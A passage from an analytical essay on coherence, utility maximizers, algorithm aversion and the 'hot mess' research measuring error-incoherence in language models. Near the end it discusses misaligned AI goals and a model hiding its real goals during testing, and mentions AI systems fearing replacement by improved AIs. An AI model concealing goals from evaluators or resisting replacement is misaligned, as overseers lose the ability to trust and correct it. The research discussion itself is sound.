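They list several weaknesses themselves. John and David look only one step ahead when they trade, but consider the whole future when they sign the contract. They also need to agree on which offers are likely and how to share the gains. Groups often fail to reach such agreements, as the trouble over weights in Harsanyi's theorem showed.

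Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replaces the short-sighted trader with an agent that compares whole plans. When several plans are acceptable, the agent avoids any that is worse than a plan it could have followed earlier. Petersen proves that such an agent never ends up following a plan that is worse, by its own preferences, than another it could have chosen. This holds even when the agent is uncertain about outcomes, as long as it plans by reasoning backwards from later choices.

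Petersen proves that if an agent like this does not know what choices lie ahead, some gaps in its preferences will always remain, however many choices it faces. Its past choices can commit it to one option without showing that it preferred that option. He gives the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule is walking towards the water, we can predict that it will drink, but this does not mean that it preferred water.

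Bales raises a separate objection, that nobody has produced a money pump for continuity. The nearest thing to one involves a person who would pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent risk of some catastrophe, and the same to avoid a 0.01 per cent risk or any smaller one. That may be unwise, but each penny lowers her risk, so she doesn't face a guaranteed loss. Bales adds that an AI system that gave infinite weight to some kinds of suffering could behave this way. He is less convinced than Thornley that the money pump for completeness fails, and suspects it succeeds if the aim is only to model how an AI behaves.

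The mathematics therefore gives agents a reason to avoid certain patterns of choice, but it doesn't show that they have to become maximizers, or even behave like maximizers, to do so.

### Is full coherence worth the trouble?

An agent might still choose to become a maximizer if that were the easiest way to protect itself from exploitation, but Bales argues that it probably isn't. A money pump harms an agent only if someone knows about its inconsistent preferences, wants to exploit them and has the right goods to trade. Even a coherent agent can lose money to fraud, threats or an investor who understands the stock market better, so an agent worried about its money might benefit more from studying finance than from looking for cycles in its preferences.

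Armstrong and colleagues made a similar point in 2013. People buy overpriced extended warranties and fall for marketing tricks, but they don't usually lose money in the same way repeatedly. The supermarket households, which no dealer ever exploited, fit this pattern. An agent that is not yet a maximizer may reasonably decide that small avoidable losses are not worth bothering with, even though a maximizer would not tolerate them.

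Full coherence also takes a lot of computation. If an agent describes the world by 30 yes-or-no facts, there are over a billion possible states, and each further fact doubles the number. It can use a cruder description, but then it ignores differences that might matter. Armstrong and colleagues infer that real agents can only approximate rationality, so they will get only part of the benefit. That part may be most of the benefit, though, so the objection is weaker than it looks. Bales suggests that an AI might behave like a maximizer only in situations that it meets often or in which others are likely to exploit it.

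Armstrong and colleagues also consider social pressure. Members of a group may agree to give up some individual rationality to hold the group together. A partner who recalculates every day whether to stay in the business is hard to rely on, so others may reward someone who has visibly stopped calculating. A maximizer can value loyalty too, if its utility function includes it, but its partners would need a way to check that it does. Armstrong and colleagues accept that the case for becoming more rational is strongest where agents compete and will exploit any weakness they find.

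Bales describes a further disadvantage of building a coherent successor when an agent's preferences are circular. The collector prefers painting A to B, B to C and C to A. A coherent successor would have to drop one of these preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C and therefore A to C. If it owns C and a dealer offers to swap it for A for a dollar, it will accept. By the collector's standards, it has paid to get a worse painting. If the successor dropped a different preference, the same problem would arise with a different pair of paintings.

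The successor would still protect her from a money pump. Starting from C, it could make at most two payments before it reached A and stopped, while the dealer could take 99 of the collector's 100 dollars if she traded for herself. She therefore has a good reason to build it if she expects to meet a persistent dealer, but not if she expects sellers who make one offer and leave. It might be cheaper still to refuse to deal with anyone who has just sold her a painting.

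### Goals that the utility function leaves out

Armstrong and colleagues' most serious reason for refusing to build a maximizer is that an agent with an incomplete understanding of its own values could permanently lose some of them, and could not estimate the loss beforehand. They call utility maximizers "totalitarian" because a maximizer will sacrifice anything missing from its utility function for the smallest gain in what the function includes. The danger grows if the maximizer keeps improving itself. The legal scholar Peter Salib has argued that AI systems would have reason to fear improved AIs too.

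In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modeled a human version of this problem, in which an employee divides her effort between several tasks, some much easier to measure than others. A bonus for the measurable task makes her work harder at it but draws her attention away from the rest. In one of their examples, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may neglect curiosity and creative thinking. The harder it is to measure the neglected task, the weaker the bonus should be, and in some cases a fixed wage with no bonus is best.

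Suppose an employee has ten hours to divide between two tasks, and the value of her work is

√(hours on task 1 × hours on task 2).

Suppose an employee divides ten hours between two tasks, and her output is the square root of the product of the hours she spends on each. If she earns a fixed wage and is willing to divide her time as her employer asks, she will spend five hours on each task and produce √(5 × 5) = 5. If she earns a bonus for each hour on the first task and cares only about money, she will spend all ten hours on it and produce √(10 × 0) = 0. The fixed wage works here because she is prepared to do a reasonable day's work without a bonus.

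A maximizer has no such habits to fall back on. If its utility function counts only the first task, it will spend all ten hours there. But a function that gives the tasks the wrong weights does much less harm than one that omits a task. Suppose it maximizes

(hours on task 1)^0.8 × (hours on task 2)^0.2.

It will then spend eight hours on the first task and two on the second, and produce √16 = 4. An agent that knows roughly what it cares about, but not in what proportions, therefore risks less than one that may have left out something it cares about. The example is extreme because its formula makes the work worthless unless both tasks get some time. Leaving out one good matters less when another can largely replace it.

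An agent with gaps in its preferences faces a related difficulty. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) criticizes the standard way of collecting data on human preferences for AI training, which makes people pick one of two options and doesn't let them say they can't compare the two. If the teacher had to choose between the cottage and the flat and picked the cottage, her answer would be recorded as a preference. A maximizer trained on that data might then pay a lot to get her a cottage she never preferred.

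### Estimates that are too good to be true

Even a correct utility function has to work with estimates, and choosing the option with the highest estimate introduces an error of its own. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in 2006. Suppose two projects are both really worth 100, and the estimate for each is equally likely to be 80 or 120. The estimates are right on average. But three times out of four at least one of them is 120, so the average estimate for the project that looks best is

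0.75 × 120 + 0.25 × 80 = 110.

With ten projects, the winning estimate is almost always 120. The harder an optimizer searches, the more likely it is to find an option whose value someone has overestimated.

The curse also favours options we know little about. For this reason, GiveWell, which recommends charities based partly on their cost-effectiveness, has refused to take expected-value estimates literally. Its co-founder Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011 that one should combine a rough estimate with what one already knows about similar charities, giving less reliable estimates less weight.

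For example, suppose charities typically do 50 units of good per dollar, with a standard deviation of 20. A well-studied charity has an estimate of 100 with a typical error of 10, and a speculative one has an estimate of 250 with a typical error of 60. If the values and errors are normally distributed, each estimate deserves a weight of 20² / (20² + error²).

| | Estimate | Typical error | Weight on the estimate | Adjusted value |
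|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-studied charity | 100 | 10 | 0.8 | 50 + 0.8 × 50 = 90 |
| Speculative charity | 250 | 60 | 0.1 | 50 + 0.1 × 200 = 70 |

The numbers are invented, but they show how the ranking can reverse. Someone who followed the raw estimates would choose the speculative charity, whose estimate is two and a half times as high.

The adjusted values are also expected values, so adjusting them is no objection to expected utility theory. A maximizer with sound beliefs would make the adjustment unprompted. But the adjustment depends on judgements that people find hard to write down, about how reliable each estimate is and what similar options are usually worth. GiveWell keeps some of those judgements outside its formula. An agent that can't yet transfer such judgements to a maximizer has a good reason to use the maximizer as a tool and keep the power to reject its results.

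The optimizer's curse also applies to choosing a maximizer. An agent that compares many designs and picks the one with the highest estimated value should expect that design to turn out worse than estimated.

### The value of waiting

An agent may think a maximizer would probably serve it well and still have reason not to build one yet. Economists have known since the 1970s that an irreversible choice gives up the chance to decide later with better information, which is a reason to wait.

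Suppose an agent's present situation is worth 70 to it. A maximizer would be worth 100 if its utility function is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the probability that it is right is 0.8. Once the agent hands over control, it can't take it back. The agent can give up 5 units of value to find out first whether the function is right, and then build the maximizer only if it is.

- Never building it is worth 70.
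- Building it now is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.
- Finding out first is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 − 5 = 89.

The agent should wait, even though building the maximizer now would be better than never building it. This result depends on the decision being irreversible. If the agent could take back control without loss whenever the maximizer turned out badly, building it now would be worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 70 = 94, and investigating first would be a waste.

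An outsider who saw this agent holding back might conclude that it didn't want a maximizer, when it was only waiting for information. People and institutions may be holding back partly for the same reason. If so, they may stop once someone can reliably test a utility function before putting it in charge. This would also support a cautious prediction about AI agents, since a capable AI unsure of its own values could do the same calculation.

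Competition changes the answer. Suppose that while the agent investigates, there is a probability p that a rival seizes control and leaves it with 0, from which it still has to subtract the cost of 5. Building now prevents this. Waiting is then worth

(1 − p) × 94 − 5,

which is more than 80 only if p is below about 9.6 per cent. A risk of roughly one in ten is enough to make the agent hand over control to a maximizer that has a one-in-five chance of being worthless to it.

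The threshold depends on how much the agent trusts the design. If the probability that the function is right were 0.6 instead of 0.8, building now would be worth 60 and waiting would be worth (1 − p) × 88 − 5. Waiting would then be better only if the risk were below about 26 per cent. An agent that overestimates its maximizer, as the optimizer's curse would lead it to do, will therefore build too soon.

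Reducing the threat would also help. In the original example, if the risk from the rival is 15 per cent, waiting is worth about 75 and the agent should build now. If an agreement with the rival cuts the risk to 5 per cent, waiting is worth about 84 and the agent should investigate first. Whether the companies now racing to build more capable AI could reach such an agreement depends on whether each can check that the others are keeping to it.

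## Have people declined to hand over control, or been unable to?

Until a trustworthy maximizer exists, an agent that is waiting for one behaves the same way as an agent that will never want one. But the capability and preference explanations lead to different predictions about narrower decisions, where people already have rules that work better than their own judgement.

If people lack only the capability to hand over a decision, they should do so whenever they know of a better rule and can easily use it, but if they value control for its own sake, they should sometimes keep the decision and accept a worse result. Suppose a buyer picks a good supplier 60 per cent of the time, a formula does so 70 per cent of the time, and each good choice is worth 1,000 dollars. A buyer who knows all this and still chooses for herself gives up an average of 100 dollars per choice to keep control. If she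 instead wrongly believes that she is right 75 per cent of the time, she would use the formula once she knew it was more accurate than she is, which is closer to the capability explanation. An experiment therefore has to measure what people believe as well as what they choose.

The disagreement explanation applies only to groups, so it plays no part in these experiments.

### What nobody knows how to build

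The case that people have been unable to hand over control starts with the utility function. In principle, one can find a person's utilities by offering her gambles, on a scale from 0 for the worst outcome to 100 for the best. If she is indifferent between moving to the coast and a gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best outcome and a 30 per cent chance of the worst, moving to the coast has a utility of 70.

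This works for a handful of outcomes. But the value of a job in another city depends on whether her partner can find work there and whether her mother is ill, among other things. If 20 yes-or-no features all affect one another's value, she has to rate more than a million combinations, which would take about two years at one a minute, day and night. Her answers would also depend on how the questions were worded, just as some people choose one bet over another but put a higher price on the one they rejected, so there may be no settled function for the questions to uncover.

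A computer could try to infer a person's goals from her past behaviour, but it would have to decide which of her choices were mistakes. In 2018 Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that behaviour alone can't settle this. The same choices fit someone who pursues her goals well and someone with the opposite goals who pursues them as badly as possible, and preferring simpler explanations does not reliably identify the right one.

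Calculating the best action is a separate problem. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined an ideal agent called AIXI. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, meaning no computer could run it exactly, however much time and memory it had. Running it would require knowing which programs eventually produce an output and which run forever, and no general method can determine this. Hutter also described a version that limits the length and running time of the programs it considers. Even with a length limit of 100 bits, about a dozen characters of text, there are more than 10³⁰ programs to consider.

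More modest problems are also hard. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent knows how its world works but gets only clues about the situation it is in. A doctor treating a disease she cannot see directly faces a problem like this. Suppose she chooses between two treatments at each visit, and the patient then shows one of two symptoms. A complete plan names a treatment for the first visit and one for every sequence of symptoms that might follow. For T visits, the number of possible plans is

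2^(2^T − 1),

which is 128 for three visits, about 2 billion for five and about 10³⁰⁸ for ten.

A good algorithm does not have to check every plan, but finding the best one can still be hard. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding the best plan over a limited number of steps is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists believe that no algorithm can solve all such problems quickly.

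These results apply to every agent, including an AI, and they concern exact solutions in the worst case. No computer can calculate perfect play in chess, yet chess programs easily beat the best human players. Intractability explains why nobody has a perfect maximizer, but a person might gain a lot from an imperfect one. The missing utility function is a more serious obstacle, because a system that searches harder for ways to achieve the wrong goal may do more damage.

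People also have limited access to their own reasons. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none gave its position as a reason, and almost all denied that position had mattered. Organizations have a similar problem, because much of what they do depends on unwritten habits. But an agent doesn't need to rewrite itself to hand over control. A person could give a machine authority over her bank account and diary without changing her brain. Her poor self-knowledge matters mainly because it makes it harder to tell the machine what she wants.

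### Formulas and experts

Predictions avoid most of these difficulties, because everyone can agree on what counts as a good one. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared experts with statistical formulas and found that the formulas did better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined the results of 136 studies on human health and behaviour. It compared mechanical prediction, which puts the facts about a case into a fixed formula, with clinical prediction, which leaves an expert to weigh them. The mechanical methods were about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, while experts were rarely much better.

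Many organizations have nevertheless gone without such formulas. Nada Sanders and Karl Manrodt's survey of 240 firms, published in 2003, found that many did not use algorithms for forecasting and that those that did made fewer errors. A survey can't show whether the other firms disliked algorithms, doubted them or had never tried them, so psychologists have studied the choice in experiments.

### Losing faith in a better forecaster

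In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked participants to act as business school admissions officers and forecast how well real students had done, using information from the students' applications. A statistical model made forecasts from the same information.

The first experiment split 361 participants into four groups. One group saw 15 of the model's forecasts along with the true results, another made 15 forecasts of their own and saw the results, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth earned $1. On average, the model's forecasts would have earned participants $1.78, and their own would have earned them $1.38.

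People who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to choose it, even if they had watched it do better than they did. The model's mistakes lowered their confidence in it, while their own larger mistakes hardly changed their confidence in themselves. Dietvorst and colleagues found the same pattern when participants ranked American states by number of airline passengers, although people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's.

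One of the experiments counts against explaining this as a preference for control. Participants chose between the model's forecasts and another person's, so they gave up control either way, but seeing the model make mistakes still made them less willing to choose it. They seem to have judged its errors more harshly than a person's, which is a matter of belief rather than preference. They were also more willing to choose the model than participants whose alternative was their own forecasts. A desire for control could explain that difference, but so could a high opinion of one's own judgement.

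According to *Understanding Algorithm Aversion*, the aversion disappears as the AI's reported error shrinks or the human forecaster's grows. The capability explanation predicts this, since people should hand over a decision once they can see that the AI is sufficiently better at it.

### A small say in the result

A second set of experiments provides stronger evidence for the preference explanation. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) asked people to forecast high-school students' percentiles on a mathematics test. Participants knew that the model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. They chose between using their own forecasts and using the model's, and some could adjust the model's forecasts if they chose to use them.

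In a laboratory experiment with 288 participants, 32 per cent of those who could not change the model's forecasts chose to use them, compared with 76 per cent of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. A later experiment, with 816 people recruited online, varied how much participants could adjust the forecasts.

| Largest adjustment allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|
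| None | 47% |
| 2 percentiles | 68% |
| 5 percentiles | 71% |
| 10 percentiles | 71% |

People seem to have wanted some part in the forecast, and they cared little how large that part was. Someone who doubts a model might reasonably want to be able to correct its worst mistakes, but an adjustment of 2 percentiles is almost useless against a typical error of 17.5. Those who could move the forecasts by up to 10 percentiles moved them by only about 5 on average. Participants who could adjust the model also made more accurate forecasts than those who could not, because more of them used it.

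People in these experiments wanted to keep some influence over the forecasts, but they were willing to give up nearly all of what they had. NICE's committees and Oregon's commissioners kept far more influence, since they could reject a result outright.

### When people prefer the machine

Other experiments have found the opposite of aversion. In 2019 Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore reported several in which people made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. The measure was the weight they put on the advice:

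(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate).

If someone first guesses that a man weighs 150 pounds, is told 170 and changes her answer to 160, she has moved 10 of the 20 pounds toward the advice, so she has given it a weight of 0.5. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. Logg and her colleagues called this algorithm appreciation.

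The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to, because the people taking advice had not seen the algorithm make mistakes and kept the final decision. The preference for the algorithm also weakened when people had to choose between its estimate and their own. Professional forecasters working in national security gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary participants did, and were less accurate as a result.

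A 2025 meta-analysis of 163 studies by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues found that people tended to prefer AI to humans when they thought the AI was more capable and did not think the task required attention to someone's individual circumstances. If either condition failed, they preferred a human. Running someone's whole life seems to require more attention to individual circumstances than almost any other task, so people might resist a general maximizer even if they thought it very capable. That resistance could still rest on a belief that the machine would treat them as an average case.

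People can get worse results by keeping the final decision. In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and combinations of the two. On average, the combinations did worse than the better of the two alone. When the AI was better than the person, adding the person usually made the results worse.

The same year, Ethan Goh and colleagues reported a randomized trial with 50 American doctors. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, an AI model released in 2023, scored 76 per cent on a test of diagnostic reasoning, against 74 per cent for those with only conventional resources. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors with conventional resources. The doctors may have valued their own judgement too highly, or they may not have known how to question the model well. In either case,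 they would not have knowingly accepted worse results to keep control.

### What people will pay for control

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) measured this payment directly in *The Control Premium*. Participants chose whether to bet on themselves or on a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and a winning bet paid 20 dollars. They had already estimated their own and their partner's chances of getting each question right, and were paid in a way that rewarded honest estimates.

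Participants with these beliefs would have bet on themselves in 56.4 per cent of the decisions if they had cared only about money, but they did so in 64.9 per cent. The average participant was willing to give up between 8 and 15 per cent of expected earnings from the bets to keep control. Overconfidence can't explain the difference, because the comparison uses participants' own estimates.

In the working paper, *The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2012), the preference for control mattered mostly when the two chances of winning were close. If they differed by more than 20 percentage points, people almost always took the better bet. Of the 83 people who could keep control by taking a worse bet, 26 did so at least once, and a few participants took a worse bet to avoid control. Giving people more information about their partner did not clearly reduce the average premium for control,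 so discomfort with betting on a stranger probably doesn't fully explain the preference.

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) tested whether people value keeping the right to decide more closely than bets on their own quiz answers do. One participant could either make a decision that affected both participants' pay or delegate it to the other. She stated the least effort the other person would have to put in for her to delegate. At that level of effort, keeping control and delegating were equally attractive to her.

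Keeping the decision and delegating it each amounted to a gamble with known chances and payoffs. Participants later valued the same gambles with no decision attached. Someone who cared only about the payoffs would have valued the two equally. The large majority valued the gamble from delegating more, by about 17 per cent on average, which means they had been demanding extra compensation for giving up the decision.

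People may keep control because they want to rely on themselves, rather than because they want power over others. Ferreira and colleagues (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, ran experiments in France and Japan to separate the desires for power, for independence from other people and for self-reliance. People in both countries valued control, and of the three desires, only self-reliance had a significant effect. If this holds outside the laboratory, people who object to a human boss having control would also object to an impartial machine having it, because they would still not be relying on themselves.

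A premium of 8 to 17 per cent is about as large as the average advantage that Grove and colleagues found for formulas. The comparison is rough, because the premium measures money and the advantage measures accuracy. But it suggests that a person who understood the evidence perfectly might still refuse a formula slightly better than her own judgement, though she would accept a much better one, as the participants did when their partner had a far higher chance of winning.

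### Choosing to be bound

People also sometimes choose to give up control. Ashraf, Karlan and Yin (2006), in *Tying Odysseus to the Mast*, worked with a bank in the Philippines to create a savings account from which customers could not normally withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. The account paid the same interest as an ordinary one, so the only financial difference was the restriction on withdrawals.

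The bank offered the account to 710 randomly chosen customers, and 202 of them, or 28.4 per cent, opened one. After a year, average savings had grown by 81 percentage points more among customers offered the account than in the control group. Women whose survey answers showed more impatience about the present than about the future were especially likely to accept, which suggests that they foresaw the temptation to spend and wanted protection from it.

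These customers handed over much less control than a maximizer would need. They chose the goal themselves, and the account could only block withdrawals. Some may even have gained control overall. J-PAL's *Commitment Savings Products in the Philippines* reports that the offer raised an index of women's decision-making power by 0.14 to 0.25 standard deviations, and links this to the women's sole control of the account. Relatives also could not press a woman to spend money she could not withdraw.

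So a general preference for keeping options open cannot explain why people have not handed over control. Many people will give up an option, permanently or for a long time, if they know which of their future choices they distrust and the restriction covers little else. The fact that 72 per cent declined the account does not show that people generally insist on keeping their options open, since some of them probably had no money to spare or no trouble saving.

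### From one decision to a whole life

None of these experiments offered participants an explicit maximizer. The statistical models were tools for a set task, and participants kept control of everything else. They knew exactly what counted as success, could see how often the model was wrong, and risked a few dollars at most.

A person considering whether to hand over control in general has none of these assurances. Her goals are unclear, nobody can show her the machine's record at running lives like hers, and she may not be able to reverse the decision. The capability explanation is therefore much stronger in the general case than in the experiments. At present it alone can explain why people have not handed over control, since no suitable maximizer exists for them to refuse.

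It is less clear how much the preference for control would grow as people gave up more decisions. If they want 10 per cent extra for every decision they give up, a machine that improved their lives by half would easily overcome their reluctance. But they may accept a formula for one decision partly because they still make a thousand others, and they could value the last few decisions far more than the first. In the experiments with small adjustments, people gave up nearly everything but wanted to keep some say. If that lets them overrule the machine in practice, they have not handed over control.

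People sometimes hand very broad control to other people. For example, a mother can sign a lasting power of attorney that lets her daughter manage her money and property if she develops dementia. By the time the daughter takes over completely, the mother may have no practical way to overrule her. People accept this because the alternative is worse and because they trust someone who knows them well. This favours the capability explanation, but only for people who expect to lose the ability to decide. We can't infer much from it about whether they would step aside while they could still manage reasonably well.

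An experiment to distinguish between the explanations would have to let people hand a machine control over many matters at once, and vary the terms of the handover. The predictions below assume that people can check the machine's record and believe it.

| Change in the offer | If only capability is missing | If people also value control |
|---|---|---|
| The machine goes from slightly better to much better than the person | Almost everyone accepts as soon as it is clearly better | Many refuse until the advantage exceeds what control is worth to them |
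| The person keeps a say too small to improve the results | Makes no difference | More people accept |
| The machine would replace a hired manager instead of the person herself | Makes no difference if the manager is as good as she is | More people accept |

To test the disagreement explanation as well, one could offer each member of a group a machine to run her own affairs, then offer the group one to run their shared affairs. If each member would accept the first offer but the group could not agree on a machine for the second, disagreement would be the obstacle.

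The assumption about the machine's record is the hardest part to arrange. People who doubt the record have good reason to keep a veto even if they place no value on control, because the veto protects them from a mistake. If they refused the machine once the veto was removed, an experimenter couldn't tell which explanation was right. A list of past predictions and results can address such doubts about a forecast, but people would need evidence that a machine running their lives serves their goals, including the ones they have never managed to state.

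## Do more intelligent agents behave more coherently?

If coherence simply rose with intelligence, people and institutions would be a poor guide to more capable AI. They would be incoherent only because they are not intelligent enough, and a more intelligent agent would have little incoherence to repair. Researchers have tried to measure the relationship since 2023, but their results conflict, partly because they have used "coherence" to mean different things.

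An agent's answers can be steady, meaning it responds to the same question the same way each time. Its preferences can be consistent, meaning they form no cycles. It can also pursue one goal throughout a long task without drifting or undoing its own work. An agent may have one of these qualities without the others. The collector's answers are perfectly steady, but her preferences are circular. A bad darts player may want only to hit the bullseye and still scatter her darts all over the board.

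### A survey of animals, people, organizations and models

In 2023 Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently. He called this the hot mess theory of intelligence and tested it by asking scientists he knew for their opinions. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026), which he co-wrote, describes the design of this test.

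Four people listed AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans, and institutions such as companies and governments, 60 entities in total. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. One of the intelligence rankers had also listed the organisms, so 14 people took part. None of them knew the hypothesis.

The question about intelligence asked how capable each entity was, regardless of how well it used its capability. The question about coherence had three versions, which Sohl-Dickstein meant to be equivalent:

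- How well can one explain the entity's behaviour as trying to optimize a single fixed utility function?
- How well does its behaviour fit a consistent set of goals?
- To what degree is it "not a hot mess of self-undermining behavior"?

Sohl-Dickstein averaged the rankings and compared them within three groups: living creatures (including people), organizations and AI models. In every group, the entities that ranked higher for intelligence tended to rank lower for coherence. The correlation looked strong among creatures and models and weaker among organizations. The participants largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence, so they may have understood coherence in different ways.

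Sohl-Dickstein described the survey as a pilot that recorded the subjective judgements of a small group with similar backgrounds. The wording of the question is a bigger problem than the sample size. In the comments on the LessWrong post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one reader points out that the first two versions of the question suggest an agent with a specific, well-defined goal. A thermostat rates as coherent on both because it is simple. The third version asks about parts of an agent working against each other, as when someone keeps making the same resolution and breaking it. An agent with complicated goals could rate as incoherent on the first two versions but coherent on the third, which comes closest to describing incoherence that leaves an agent worse off by its own standards.

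The way the participants chose organizations may also have produced a negative correlation that doesn't exist among organizations in general. Suppose half of all organizations are intelligent and half are coherent, with no connection between the two, and that an organization becomes well known if it is either. Then half of the well-known intelligent organizations are coherent, but all of the well-known unintelligent ones are, because an unintelligent organization has to be coherent to become well known.

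Even an accurate ranking would not show that incoherent agents are harmless. A person's behaviour is harder to explain by a single goal than an amoeba's, but people can easily kill amoebas. The US Congress ranked among the least coherent organizations in the survey, but its laws bind more than 300 million people. Sohl-Dickstein himself suggested that an agent's effective capability is roughly its total capability multiplied by the share it applies coherently. By that formula, an agent with a capability of 100 that applies 30 per cent of it coherently has an effective capability of 30, while an agent with a capability of 10 that applies 90 per cent has an effective capability of only 9.

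He also accepted that the trend might reverse if sufficiently intelligent agents examined their own behaviour and made themselves more coherent. Omohundro predicted this, and a survey of existing entities can't rule it out.

### Splitting errors into bias and variance

Hägele and colleagues replaced opinions with measurements. They gave AI models the same question or task many times, usually at least 30, and split the resulting error into two parts:

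error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. Variance measures how widely its individual answers scatter around that average. Error-incoherence is the share of the error that comes from variance:

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error.

Suppose two models try to fix a bug in a program, and ten automatic tests check each attempt. A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, so the target is 1 on every test. Model A passes the same five tests every time and always fails the other five. Model B passes each test on a random half of its attempts.

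| | Error | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

Both models fail half the tests. Model A's failures are all bias, because its result on each test never varies. Model B averages 0.5 on each test, which is 0.5 short of the target, so its squared bias is 0.25. Each of its results is also 0.5 from that average, so its variance is 0.25 as well. Hägele and colleagues compare failures dominated by bias to the consistent pursuit of a wrong goal, and failures dominated by variance to industrial accidents.

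Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all released in 2025. The models answered multiple-choice questions on science (from the GPQA test) and general knowledge (from MMLU), fixed bugs in real software, and answered safety questions, for example about being disconnected. On one safety question, Sonnet 4 switched between the two options on almost every attempt, although Hägele and colleagues chose this example because its variance was among the highest in their data.

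The clearest finding is that error-incoherence was higher on questions where a model reasoned for longer, and on coding tasks where it took more actions. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could be the cause. To check this, Hägele and colleagues compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with longer reasoning than usual had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, though they were about equally accurate. This comparison controls for difficulty, but it doesn't prove that long reasoning causes inconsistency, because a model may reason for longer when it has already become confused.

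The results for model size are mixed. On easy general-knowledge questions, larger Qwen3 models had lower error-incoherence than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with size, though this trend was noisy. Larger models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty, but on the hardest questions their bias fell faster than their variance, so variance made up a larger share of the remaining error. Google's Gemma 3 models showed a similar pattern on the hardest general-knowledge questions, while Meta's Llama 3 models did not.

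Hägele and colleagues also trained small neural networks to imitate an optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance. They learned which point the optimizer was moving towards before they learned to follow its path reliably.

Two methods lowered error-incoherence. Letting models reason more reduced it slightly in all but Sonnet 4. Averaging several attempts had a larger effect, because it divides the variance by the number of attempts and leaves the bias unchanged. If Model B averaged four attempts, its variance would fall from 0.25 to 0.0625 and its error-incoherence from 0.5 to 0.2. But an agent can't average several attempts at an action it can't undo, such as sending an email or deleting a file.

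In a blog post about their research, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as "inconsistent". Their results fit that description, and they contradict both any simple version of the hot mess theory and the view that scale makes errors more systematic.

### What does a high share of variance mean?

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence does not measure the size of the errors. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would have an error-incoherence of almost 1, yet it would rarely be wrong. A broken model that gave the same answer to every question would have an error-incoherence of 0.

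In the coding example, a more reliable model can have a higher error-incoherence. If a model passes a test with probability p, its error on that test is 1 − p and its variance is p(1 − p), so its error-incoherence is p. A third model that passes every test 99 per cent of the time therefore has an error-incoherence of 0.99, about twice Model B's, although it fails only one-fiftieth as often.

The same post argues that bias is a poor sign of a wrong goal, because it may come from a lack of ability. The smallest networks in the optimizer experiment failed consistently because they could not follow the path, not because they had a different goal. A model hiding its real goals during testing might also look friendly and slightly erratic.

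A member of the research team replied in the comments that the term "coherence" had confused readers, and suggested the more precise "cross-sample error-consistency". The researcher also conceded that some of the writing had overstated what the results imply for AI safety, especially for superintelligent systems. The paper now uses the term "error-incoherence", but it still concludes that future AI systems are less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently.

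One commenter defended that conclusion by arguing that a very capable system with the wrong goal could work out the best action for that goal and would usually have no reason to vary it, so its failures should look alike. If capable models fail differently each time, that is some evidence that they are not such systems. Another reader answered that the best strategy is sometimes random. In rock, paper, scissors, a perfect player picks among the three moves at random with equal probability, so her choices vary even though she is maximizing. This exception matters little for exam questions, which have one right answer.

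The defence is reasonable, but the evidence for it is weak, because the experiments mostly measure how models fail at assigned tasks. They don't show what the models prefer, or whether those preferences are coherent.

### Fitting utility functions to language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences of 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked the models to choose between pairs of them. They repeated the questions with the options in both orders and recorded how often each model chose each option.

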